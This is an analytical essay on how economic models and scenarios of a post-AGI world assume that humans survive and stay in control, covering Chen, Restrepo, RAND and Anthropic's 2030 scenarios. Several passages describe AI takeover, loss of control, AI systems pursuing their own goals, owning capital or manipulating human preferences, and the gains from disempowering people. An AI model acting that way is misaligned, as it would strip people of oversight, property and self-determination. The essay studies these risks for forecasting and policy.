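# How economic models and scenarios of a world after AGI assume that humans survive

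## What it means for a forecast to assume that people survive

A forecast of average wages in 2050 covers only the futures in which people are alive in 2050 to earn them. Forecasters of wages, pensions or house prices rarely mention this assumption, and for most purposes they don't need to. Leaving it out is harder to justify when the subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive work people do. Some of the people trying to build AGI think it could kill everyone or take control of the world from humans.

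Economists, AI companies, central banks and policy institutes have produced many growth models, scenarios and policy plans for a world after AGI, and most of them describe a world where people hold property and run governments. The assumption that people survive enters these works in different places, and it is harmful in some but not in others.

A conditional forecast holds only if some event happens, whether or not the forecaster mentions the event. An unconditional forecast averages over every branch of the future, weights each branch by its probability, and includes the branches in which humanity has died out. One identity connects them:

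E[X] = p · E[X | survival] + (1 − p) · E[X | no survival]

Here X is the quantity of interest, say total wages in 2050, and E[X] is its expected value, the probability-weighted average over all futures. The probability that humanity is still alive at that date is p, and the probability that it is not is 1 − p. The vertical bar means "given that", so E[X | survival] is the average over only those futures in which people are alive.

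Suppose an economist expects total wages to double from 100 to 200 if people survive, and p is 0.95. Total wages are zero if nobody works, so the unconditional forecast is 0.95 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = 190. The result depends a good deal on the choice of X. The *average* wage is undefined if nobody earns a wage, so only the conditional forecast makes sense for it. For output, an unconditional forecast could rise as the chance of survival fell, because automated factories might keep producing after the last person had died, perhaps more than before.

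The chance of survival also depends on how far ahead the forecast looks. If the extinction hazard (the probability per year that humanity dies out) were a constant 0.5%, the chance of humanity surviving from 2026 to 2050 would be 0.995^24, or about 89%.

A forecast can reasonably be conditional on survival, but a reader or planner who treats E[X | survival] as E[X] is making a mistake.

### Being alive, owning things, governing

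A forecast that assumes "people survive" usually assumes that they are alive, still own things and still govern. The survival condition is the assumption that humanity is alive in the future the forecast describes. The influence condition is the further assumption that people own, decide and govern in that future. Authors can make either assumption without stating it.

Human survival, ownership and control of institutions are separable in principle. People could survive but own nothing if a state or the AI systems held all the capital. They could also hold legal title to everything but no longer control the institutions that give the title its value. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, points out that a property right is often a row in a database run by a state or a corporation, and that enforcement ultimately depends on the state's monopoly on violence and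 its willingness to act. A model that takes property rights as given therefore assumes something about government, even if no government appears in its equations.

Different schools of thought about AI drop different parts of this bundle of assumptions. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert statements into three views. On the "dominance" view, whoever first builds superintelligence can overpower everyone else. People are alive and somebody governs, but everyone else's property is safe only as long as the winner respects it. On the "extinction" view, humanity loses control and either dies out or permanently loses its say. On the "replacement" view, AI takes over much or nearly all human work but leaves the economic and political order standing. People stay in the economy "even if only as capital holders and consumers", as most economic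 models of AGI also assume.

To make this exact, we can split the identity again. Let q be the probability that people still own, decide and govern, given that they are alive. A forecast that assumes both conditions covers only p × q of the total probability. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.8, both invented for the example, that is 76%. Of the remaining 24%, 19 percentage points are disempowerment, in which people live on but no longer decide what happens to them, and 5 are death.

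### How openly authors leave the other futures out

Some authors state the exclusion and defend it, as Chen does in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (March 2026). Chen tested how the financial system would withstand very fast adoption of AI. In the model, a firm saves money by replacing workers with AI, but the lost wages reduce spending, which shrinks other firms' margins and leads them to replace workers too. New kinds of human work counteract this loop. If AI capability grows faster than a certain threshold, though, the new work can't keep up, and the labour share (the fraction of national income that goes to workers) falls toward zero unless the government intervenes. With capability growing at 20% a year, consumption in Chen's simulations falls by 5 to 12% over ten years, which is about as bad as the 2007–2009 financial crisis or worse.

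Chen says in the abstract and introduction that the analysis excludes existential risk, and explains why in a footnote. A slump and a loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people cannot stop or correct them, are "logically independent", meaning either can happen without the other. This is true, and it is enough because Chen claims only that certain conditions would produce a crisis, and calls the work "a stress test, not a forecast".

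But two events can be logically independent and still tend to occur together, as thunder and rain do. If fast progress in AI makes both a slump and a loss of control more likely, then the missing branch is more probable than usual in the worlds where Chen's spiral runs away. The model also relies on the influence condition. Chen caps the share of tasks that AI can ever take over at between 40 and 80%, partly because the law will require human involvement in some of them, and such a cap lasts only as long as people make the law.

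A reader's comment under the essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever* defends the same exclusion on different grounds. The commenter, writing about personal saving, advises preparing for futures that last a long time and that one can affect, and mostly ignoring those "where we all die soon". In a later edit, the commenter concedes that such futures make saving less valuable relative to spending, though not by much unless they are very probable. This concession strengthens the defence because it shows when the defence would fail.

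Other authors mention the exclusion only in a caveat. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, graded loss of control by severity and persistence, from easily contained deviations up to a "strict" form that includes human extinction. They placed the scenarios by economic impact and noted only in a footnote that they had left out human disempowerment "due to its uncertain nature". Their scale therefore includes human extinction but leaves out futures in which people survive without a say.

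Forecasts that do not mention extinction are the hardest to judge, because an author may think it too unlikely to matter, think it irrelevant to the question, or never have thought about it, and the text looks the same in all three cases. Kulveit objects mainly to this silence, arguing that the assumptions are so basic that economists do not list them, so nobody checks them when AGI might break them. One commenter on the essay replied that the charge needs examples, and thought that predictions of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share do not fail merely because some AI systems become consumers or shape what people want. That seems right for many results about totals and shares, but it is much less clear for claims about who ends up better off.

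### How large the missing branch might be

The newest panel of experts puts the risk well above one in a million, which would make 1 − p too large to ignore. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026 how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The Institute asked for separate answers for two worlds, one in which AI remains a capable assistant in 2030 and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

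| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Models of a world after AGI describe something close to the rapid case, so the lower row is the relevant comparison. These experts also think the danger grows with the speed of progress, which answers the point about thunder and rain. The figures are for the death of more than 10% of people, which would include any sudden extinction, so a consistent forecaster must put the probability of sudden extinction at or below them, possibly far below. They do not include disempowerment without mass death.

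Individual estimates from inside the field are higher. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a range of 10 to 25%, which people often cite as a probability of extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes him as giving that range for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In September 2025 he gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). He doesn't mention extinction in either quotation, and both could describe a future in which billions of people are alive.

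Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, defined the event more carefully. He opened a lecture in Toronto that November by saying he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and a person could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He put the chance of this at "something like a coin flip" if development went on as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow it down. He treated death as a separate question, thinking it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, but said that a takeover would end human self-determination even if everyone lived. His figure therefore applies directly to q, the influence condition, and only indirectly to p.

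Christiano gave two other estimates that month, which are consistent with this one because they concern different events. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for a takeover in the coming year. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports his one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence *able* to overthrow the government could exist within a year. The second estimate can be higher because an AI system may have that power and not use it.

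The survey that authors still cite most dates from 2023, when Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Chen's footnote relies on this survey, which predates three years of very rapid progress. The question also combines the survival condition with the influence condition, so nobody can recover p from the answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% for an adapted version of the question, which people at a Harvard event answered before the event began. The first explanation the paper gives is that the audience was self-selected.

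Sceptics have good grounds for distrusting all of these figures. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, whose own estimate is 10 to 20%, said that anybody who produces such a probability is "just making a wild guess", according to Axios in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Yann LeCun, another pioneer, also calls every such number a wild guess, but he thinks the event is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists him at below 0.01% and the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, but warns that the people on its list mean different things by doom. The objection from people who hold the replacement view, as Amadori and colleagues describe them, is more substantive. They expect slower progress and do not think AI will ever give anyone, or anything, the power to overturn the existing order. Even some of the Institute's forecasters expected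 smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before one could kill a tenth of humanity.

These objections apply to any precise value of p, including 1, which is the value a forecast uses when someone reads it as unconditional. An economist who agrees with LeCun can reasonably leave out the branch in which people don't survive, and needs only a sentence to say so. For a forecast of wages in 2050, omitting a branch with a probability of 1 or 2% matters less than the error anyone should expect in the forecast. The omission begins to matter when a plan can change the branch's probability, since the best plan may then be different.

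### Five questions to put to a model or plan

- Who is alive at the date in question?
- Who owns the machines?
- Who enforces that ownership?
- What probability do the authors attach to the futures they leave out?
- Can the policy under study change that probability?

In Chen's stress test, everyone stays alive throughout, and the worst that happens to people is that they lose wages and jobs. Human investors own the AI and receive its earnings as capital income. They spend a smaller share of that income than workers spend of their wages. Courts, lenders and a tax authority handle enforcement, and the tax authority is strong enough to tax computing power and pay the proceeds to displaced workers. The survey's 5% probability appears only in the footnote and is not used in any equation.

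The answer to the last question is yes. Besides transfers and retraining, Chen proposes slowing AI down by requiring safety tests before companies deploy frontier models, and possibly licences for the largest training runs. In the model, the only benefit of these measures is that they keep automation below the speed at which the spiral runs away. But they are also some of the measures that people who fear a loss of control ask for. If they lower that risk at all, Chen's model omits the benefit, and the case for slowing AI down is stronger than it appears in the stress test.

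## Restrepo's growth model of a fully automated economy

Chen's stress test capped the share of tasks that AI can ever take over. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) removes the cap and asks what happens to wages and growth if computers can do every kind of work people do now and computing power keeps growing. The model is short enough that we can check line by line which of its results depend on people being alive.

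### Tasks, skills and computing power

Restrepo models the economy as a list of kinds of work, from producing energy to writing novels. A computer needs α units of computing power to do what a person does in a day, and α varies by kind of work. He defines AGI as the point at which α is finite for every kind of work, so that enough computing power can replace any worker. For physical work, he counts energy and machinery as part of computing power. He treats a therapist's "human touch" as a high α, assuming that a machine could make up for lacking it with enough extra computation.

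The amount done of any one kind of work is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of people doing it and Q is the computing power assigned to it. A production function F turns all the different amounts of work into output. It has constant returns to scale, meaning that output doubles if every kind of work doubles. Total computing power grows without limit, for reasons outside the model, while the number of people with each skill stays fixed.

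Some work is a bottleneck, meaning that output cannot keep growing unless the economy does more and more of it or the value of that work rises without limit. Restrepo's examples include feeding people, producing energy, science, policing and national security. Other work is supplementary, and the economy can grow forever on a fixed amount of it. His examples include the arts, hospitality and judicial work.

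In Restrepo's model, machines eventually take on all bottleneck work, because that work has to keep expanding and the number of people doesn't. People may still do some of it alongside the machines. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it for such low wages that computing power earns more elsewhere.

### Why wages stop growing

Suppose all work is a bottleneck, so that computers are busy on every task. A person who does a day's work then frees α units of computing power for use elsewhere. To the economy that person is worth exactly α extra units, so we can add people and machines into a single stock. With constant returns, output is proportional to the stock:

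Y = A · (Q + Σ CEU(s) · H(s))

Q is now total computing power, A is the output from one more unit of it, and H(s) is the number of people with skill s. CEU(s), short for compute-equivalent units, is the computing power needed to replicate the most demanding work those people can do. The sum runs over all skills.

In a competitive market, a worker earns what they add to output, which is A · CEU(s). No firm would pay more, because it could buy the equivalent computing power instead. Neither A nor CEU(s) grows in the long run, so wages level off while output rises with Q. The labour share equals the human share of the total stock of computing power, and it tends to zero. People in unautomated supplementary work earn even less than A · CEU(s), since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

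As an illustration, a small invented economy has 100 clerks and 100 plumbers, who cannot do each other's jobs. Replicating a clerk's work takes one unit of computing power, and replicating a plumber's takes four. Daily output in dollars is 100 × √(clerical work × plumbing). Before AGI, the economy produces $10,000 a day and each worker earns $50.

After AGI, the best plan splits the combined stock, R, equally between the two kinds of work. That gives R/2 of clerical work and R/8 of plumbing, so output is 100 × √(R²/16), or 25R. A is therefore $25, a clerk earns $25 a day and a plumber earns $100.

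| Computing power | Daily output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AGI) | $10,000 | $10,000 | 100% |
| 500 | $25,000 | $12,500 | 50% |
| 4,500 | $125,000 | $12,500 | 10% |
| 49,500 | $1,250,000 | $12,500 | 1% |

The actual imbalance could be far greater. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain, and 10^54 for all the computers the economy might eventually have. Even at the top of the range for brains, eight billion people would provide less than one part in 10^26 of the total computing power.

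Total wages went up in the example, and Restrepo proves that they never fall below their level before AGI. He argues that a representative group of workers could always set up a "no-AGI zone" and produce what they did before, so an efficient market must pay them at least that much. The clerk and the plumber together earn $125 a day, compared with the $100 they would make in such a zone.

But the clerk's own wage has halved, and she can't recover it by moving to the zone alone. She needs a plumber, who would have to be paid the $100 he already earns outside. That is everything the pair would produce, leaving nothing for her. The proof therefore shows that total wages don't fall, but it doesn't rule out a fall in hers.

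In *Discussion*, their published comment on the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured". Restrepo's comparison starts from an economy with no automation, but today's economy is already partly automated. The commentators doubt that going from there to full automation would also help workers.

### Where living people and their property enter

The model fixes H(s), the number of people with each skill, and so assumes that humans survive. Nobody is born or dies. The model also has no household with a budget. Restrepo adds the income from computing power to wages and concludes that society gets richer. His conference slides describe Y as "output or utility", so whatever the economy produces counts as human welfare.

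In one part of the chapter, a planner divides computing power between science and production to maximise the discounted utility of output over an infinite horizon. Leaving out extinction makes little difference here, since a constant hazard that nobody can change would act like a higher discount rate. For example, if computing power grows 20% a year, the discount rate is 2% and the model's other two parameters equal 1, adding an extinction hazard of 1% a year lowers the best share for science from 48% to 47%. The omission would matter much more if the planner could use computing power to reduce the hazard. Restrepo mentions reducing existential risks as a possible use for it, but no equation includes this effect.

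If the number of people is set to zero, output becomes A · Q and still grows at the same rate as computing power. Restrepo's title means that the economy would not miss our work, but the algebra is the same if the people themselves are gone. In the example, the owners of the 500 units of computing power receive $12,500 a day whether or not the 200 workers are there.

A popular argument for why AGI would keep humans around is that it could still gain by trading with us. Even a far superior being has limited time, so it may pay others to do some of the work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode on Restrepo's chapter, Benzell and Fradkin suggest reading his model as a formal version of this argument. The model does show that people would earn something. But once machines work on every task, workers receive the full value of what they add, and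 the owners of the machines gain nothing from the trade. If the workers also take up land or energy that the owners could use, the owners are worse off for having them there. The owners clearly benefit from having workers only during the transition, while some essential work still needs people.

So people's safety in this economy depends on the influence condition. In a footnote, Restrepo defends his claim about shared gains by saying that "we own these other factors just as we own labor", meaning land and other scarce resources. The no-AGI zone also needs land, and its inhabitants can keep it only if others let them. Yet Restrepo lists policing and national security as bottleneck work, so machines would do most of the work of enforcing property rights. Judges might still be human, since he lists judicial work as supplementary.

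Thompson and colleagues worry that AI companies' shareholders could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer be paid what they add to output. Restrepo suggests a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, but both need a government strong enough to make the owners share. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) explicitly states that humans and AI can accumulate capital side by side as long as the AI respects human property.

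### When the wage doesn't cover food and rent

Suppose it costs $30 a day to stay alive, and the clerk earns $25 and owns no computing power. Restrepo's model keeps the number of clerks fixed, so she goes on working forever even though she can't live on her wage.

If we change the model so that clerks die when they can't pay for food, losing all 100 clerks would reduce output by only 0.2% in an economy with 49,500 units of computing power. The owners' income and the long-run growth rate would stay the same.

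Wages could also fall a lot further. If better software made clerical work 10,000 times cheaper to replicate, and plumbing no cheaper, a clerk would earn 25 cents a day and a plumber $10,000. Total wages would still rise, as the proof requires. (If software improved equally for both jobs, neither wage would move, because each unit of computing power would gain value as fast as people became cheaper to replicate.)

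The cost of living may also rise. Restrepo concedes that his argument about wages fails if the economy depends on other finite resources, since people in the no-AGI zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. That seems plausible for energy, but I'd want to see more of an argument for land, especially if people in the no-AGI zone don't own any.

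Economists can make survival an outcome of a model. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, describes both humans and machines as entities that use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and supply services in return. Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* quotes Korinek's summary: "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity". In this framework, a group that can't pay for its upkeep can shrink. Korinek set out to show that a "machine-only" economy is feasible. A second talk, *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), covers a "Malthusian race" and the question of who owns the machines.

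### RAND's Tool World and Agent World

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has published a model that compares an economy of machine workers with one that keeps AI as a tool. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, simulates both from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only makes people more productive. In Agent World, AI agents can also replace workers and researchers, and can make more of themselves:

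Tool World: Y = K^0.35 · (T · L)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 · (T · (L + ωN))^0.65

K is physical capital, T is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. The number of agents grows in proportion to the stock of computing hardware until a "takeoff" year between 2026 and 2030. After that, each fall in the price of computing can also raise the number of agents that a given stock of hardware supports. Agents also do research, which raises T.

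Across 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn parameters, Agent World grows by 5.8% a year on average and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045 Agent World's economy is about 3.6 times as large. In 2% of the simulations Tool World comes out ahead, because the agents are too few and too inefficient.

The human population follows the same path in both worlds, a US projection in which growth slows from 0.7% to 0.5% a year. It follows this path even in simulations that end up with thousands of agents for every person.

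The model does not specify who consumes the output. Between 20 and 30% of it goes into investment, and up to another 10% buys computing hardware. Sytsma measures welfare by total output, so the chips that run additional agents count as a benefit to people. Sytsma admits in a footnote that it "may be problematic" to assume that the agents' work benefits humans, since the agents could develop interests of their own or the returns could go mainly to AI systems.

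Sytsma is equally open about leaving out loss of control. He assumes from the abstract onwards that someone has solved AI safety, and says that the model has "no notion of AI misbehavior or catastrophe". He argues that policymakers need to know the size of the gain before they can weigh it against the danger, and that if nobody can make agents safe, the case for Tool World gets stronger. This defence is fair as long as readers do weigh the gain against the danger.

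The report estimates, as a first step, that the unmodelled advantages of Tool World, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to justify giving up Agent World. The figure depends on how much the planner dislikes risk. Sytsma considers this a low bar, because preventing extinction could plausibly be worth an infinite amount.

The result implies that the planner who minds risk least would accept up to about a 10% chance of extinction at the start of Agent World rather than choose Tool World. For this planner, Tool World needs 23% more output to match Agent World. The planner's utility is proportional to the square root of output, so the two worlds are equally good when the chance of extinction, d, satisfies (1 − d) × √1.23 = 1. This calculation counts deaths only as output lost before 2045. The more cautious planners in the same table would refuse any risk of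 extinction, because their utility falls to minus infinity as output approaches zero. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how the utility function behaves near zero, where economists have no data.

### Kulveit's objections

In a February 2026 essay, Kulveit objects to assumptions that economists leave unstated and calls most economic modelling of this kind irrelevant or misleading. He thinks the hard part of building a model is choosing what to leave out.

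One assumption Kulveit questions is that only people consume. If AI systems own capital and have goals, he argues, their spending should probably count as consumption. Output could then grow enormously without any of the growth reaching people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this by subtracting the resources that AI agents use up from what people can consume or reinvest. If the agents' use of resources grows faster than productivity, the economy in the model looks prosperous for a while and then collapses.

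Another assumption is that people's preferences stay roughly fixed. Kulveit compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents. Her parents can change what she wants by coercion or manipulation, but often they only need to point out the consequences. Thompson and colleagues note that Restrepo's function F combines production with consumers' utility, so it takes tastes as given. If AI can change tastes, an increase in customer satisfaction is weak evidence that people are better off. Kulveit suggests that the law might have to protect human minds as it now protects children's.

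His point that property depends on power applies to an economy in which machines do the policing, though economists disagree about how long humans would keep their property in such an economy.

To show how quickly such problems add up, Kulveit imagines an analysis that assumes away ten considerations, each of which could reverse its result. If each assumption has a 60% chance of being right, he says, the analysis holds in 0.6% of worlds. This calculation (0.6^10 ≈ 0.006) treats the assumptions as independent.

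The assumptions probably aren't independent. Whether people keep their property, whether AI systems own capital and whether AI reshapes what people want all depend partly on whether humans stay in control. Suppose humans have a 50% chance of staying in control, and each assumption is 90% likely to hold if they do and 30% likely if they don't. Each is still 60% likely overall, but the chance that all ten hold is about 17%, nearly thirty times Kulveit's figure. With other patterns of dependence, it could be anything from zero to 60%. Kulveit points out that some economists combine assumptions that are in tension with each other, which would lower the chance that all ten hold.

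The calculation also applies only to conclusions that depend on all ten assumptions. Restrepo's result that the labour share tends to zero doesn't depend on who owns the machines or what the owners want, and the share would fall to zero immediately if everyone died. His claim that society gets richer depends on many more assumptions.

### Economists' habits, and what a narrow model can claim

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks training in economics is part of the problem. He argues that students learn to sort the world into labour and capital, and that "capital" makes them think of a machine that sits idle until somebody uses it. AGI could found companies and learn new jobs like a person, but factories could also produce more of it like a machine. Byrnes also complains that courses dwell on mutually beneficial trade and neglect the option of killing people and taking their property,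 which is sometimes more profitable. That option is hard to ignore in the limit of Restrepo's model, where the owners of the machines gain nothing from trading with workers.

Byrnes's evidence is his conversations with economists and what prominent ones have written. Some of his readers reply that economists, like most academics, expect weaker AI. I think these readers have a point, because standard economic models give dramatic results when they include AGI. In *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham admits that he worked on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. When he did ask, the standard models implied unprecedented economic effects, and he also expected politics to change.

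The best reply to both critics is that a model is supposed to leave things out. Restrepo wants to know what happens to wages as computing power grows, and adding coups and wars would make the answer harder to see. Kulveit accepts this. He distinguishes between following every important consideration, into politics or military technology if necessary, and studying one mechanism while stating clearly where the model stops applying. He objects to narrow analysis presented as broad. He also names Korinek as the main example of an economist who avoids the mistakes he describes.

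Sytsma does well by that standard, repeatedly stating the report's assumptions about safety. Restrepo's chapter is more mixed. He numbers his premises about algorithms and computing power and derives his results on growth and the labour share from them. But he also writes that "the arrival of AGI cannot make us collectively worse off", because people could always go back to living as they did before. That holds only if they are alive, still have land to live on and can count on someone to defend it, and his numbered premises include none of these conditions.

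## Anthropic's three economic scenarios for 2030

Anton Korinek, whom Kulveit names as the main economist to avoid these mistakes, now works at Anthropic. In September 2026 he and four co-authors published a model of how AI might change the US economy by 2030. One co-author, Charles Jones, has also built models that weigh growth against the risk of human extinction. They openly leave that risk out of the 2030 model, and given Jones's earlier work, they can hardly have overlooked it.

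*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes three futures: modest, substantial and extreme change. Anthropic's public web page *What will our economic future look like?* explains the results and lets visitors enter their own expectations. Both disclose that the scenarios leave out the possibility that humans don't survive, but the web page doesn't mention this in its main text.

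### From tasks to GDP

The model treats the economy as a collection of tasks, such as reviewing contracts, and counts each contract review as one instance of the task. A worker or a machine performs each instance. AI can make the worker more productive (augmentation) or replace the worker in that instance (automation). In the model, AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of US workers. It does not change how builders, cleaners and drivers do their jobs.

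The effect on productivity, meaning output from given amounts of labour and capital, is roughly

Productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × a

where 0.6 is the labour share before AI. The share of the economy's human work that AI can affect, weighted by wages, is m, and the share of that work people actually do with AI is d. The gain on each instance, measured in natural logarithms, is a. In the extreme scenario the formula gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.144, and the exact solution is a gain of 13.4%. GDP rises by much more than this, mainly because higher returns attract investment. The capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

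Who receives the gain also depends partly on the share of AI use that is automation and the number of new human tasks that appear for each automated one. Two other inputs that vary are how hard displaced office workers find it to move into other occupations and how fast employers in those occupations post openings.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
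| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that is automation | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

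Without AI, GDP in the model would grow by 2% a year, with a labour share of 60% and unemployment of 3.8%.

In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed, and those with jobs earn 11.5% less than they would without AI. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher, because AI makes the rest of the economy more productive but can't do manual work. GDP is a third larger than it would be without AI, but workers' total earnings, at 45% of GDP, are almost exactly the same, so nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. According to the paper, a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore the lost income of cognitive workers, but transfers of that scale in response to technological change have no precedent.

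In an August 2026 survey, the authors asked 10,980 US adults when AI will match skilled professionals at eight tasks, how much people will use it, how much time it saves, how often it will work alone, and how long a displaced worker will need to find a job in a new occupation. The median respondent expected AI to match skilled professionals at six of the eight tasks by 2030. When the authors ran the model on each person's answers, the median result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP 8.6% above the path without AI.

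The eight tasks range from routine business emails to a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and 39% of respondents expected AI to make such a discovery by 2030. Because m is based on a simple count of the tasks, adding the Nobel-level discovery to a respondent's list raises m by about 7 percentage points, the same as adding bookkeeping. In the model, AI that can outdo the best scientists has the same effect as AI that can do slightly more office work. The survey included no questions about whether people could control such a system.

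### Who is alive, and who owns the capital

In the scenarios, the labour force grows by 0.33% a year with or without AI. Every month, everyone in the labour force is either employed or unemployed, so AI can put people out of work but can't kill them.

Unlike in Restrepo's economy, output in the three scenarios depends on human workers. Machines never take over manual work, and the different kinds of work are complements, so if the number of workers fell to zero, output would too. Every GDP figure in the table therefore depends on the assumption that humans survive, and an unconditional forecast would multiply each figure by the probability of survival.

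The paper builds in the influence condition through its assumptions about ownership and taxation. Households save and hold wealth, capital owners receive the returns on capital, and a government taxes households to pay for research. The paper doesn't divide the owners into groups or ask how they might use their money. In the extreme scenario, capital owners receive 55% of national income and would have to give up a good part of their gain to compensate office workers. The paper describes the question of which institutions could bring about shared prosperity as beyond its framework, and it lists political economy among its omissions.

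### What Anthropic discloses, and where

The first caveat in the paper's introduction is that the model omits catastrophic risks, along with politics, business cycles and financial disruption, all of which "could be important in any of our scenarios". Earlier, the authors say that the scenarios are not predictions and that they attach no probabilities to them. Each scenario is therefore conditional on human survival as well as on its inputs. The abstract and the conclusions don't mention catastrophic risks.

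The web page is aimed at a much larger audience. Its opening paragraphs say that society is far wealthier in the fastest scenarios, so "the challenge is making sure that the gains are broadly shared". The discussion of the extreme scenario calls this the main challenge. Near the end, the main text says that the model has limits and gives "hyper-capable robots" as an example of what the model leaves out. Catastrophic risks appear only in the closing disclaimer, as the last item in a list of omissions.

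The claim about sharing is correct within the model, because the model excludes every other large problem. But a visitor to the page wants to know what the real challenge would be if AI became this powerful, and the model can't show whether sharing is a bigger problem than the dangers it leaves out. Anthropic could easily have moved the words "possible catastrophic risks" from the disclaimer to the paragraph about robots.

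At least one news article, Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, reports that the scenarios don't account for catastrophic risks from AI itself. It adds that three Anthropic researchers had warned that same week that advanced AI could pose an existential threat to humanity.

### The extreme scenario probably needs self-improving AI

According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario "would likely require recursively self-improving AI" that is adopted quickly for knowledge work. Such AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research faster. Many people who worry about a loss of control expect the danger to be greatest under this condition, because people would have less time to test each new system and would rely more on AI to do the testing. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey also saw more danger in rapid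 progress.

The model has no equation for self-improvement. Korinek and colleagues explain that the gains from self-improvement are in effect "hard-coded" into the parameter *a*, the productivity gain on each instance, which rises from 0.45 in mid-2026 to 0.80 in 2030 in the extreme scenario. A user of the web page can therefore assume more self-improvement by choosing a larger productivity gain, which raises GDP without making anything in the model more dangerous.

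The model includes ordinary research, but AI's effect on it is tiny. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than without AI. The research budget is a fixed share of GDP in any given year, and extra research takes decades to pay off in full. The authors call their estimate of these effects "likely a lower bound", because better ideas never lead to better AI in the model. More than one economist who read a draft also thought the authors might be underestimating how much AI could speed up technological progress.

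Two months later, METR, an outside nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, found evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index of benchmark scores, gave a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

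Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when the data include models from other companies. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

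METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. In August, the company reported publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it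 plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

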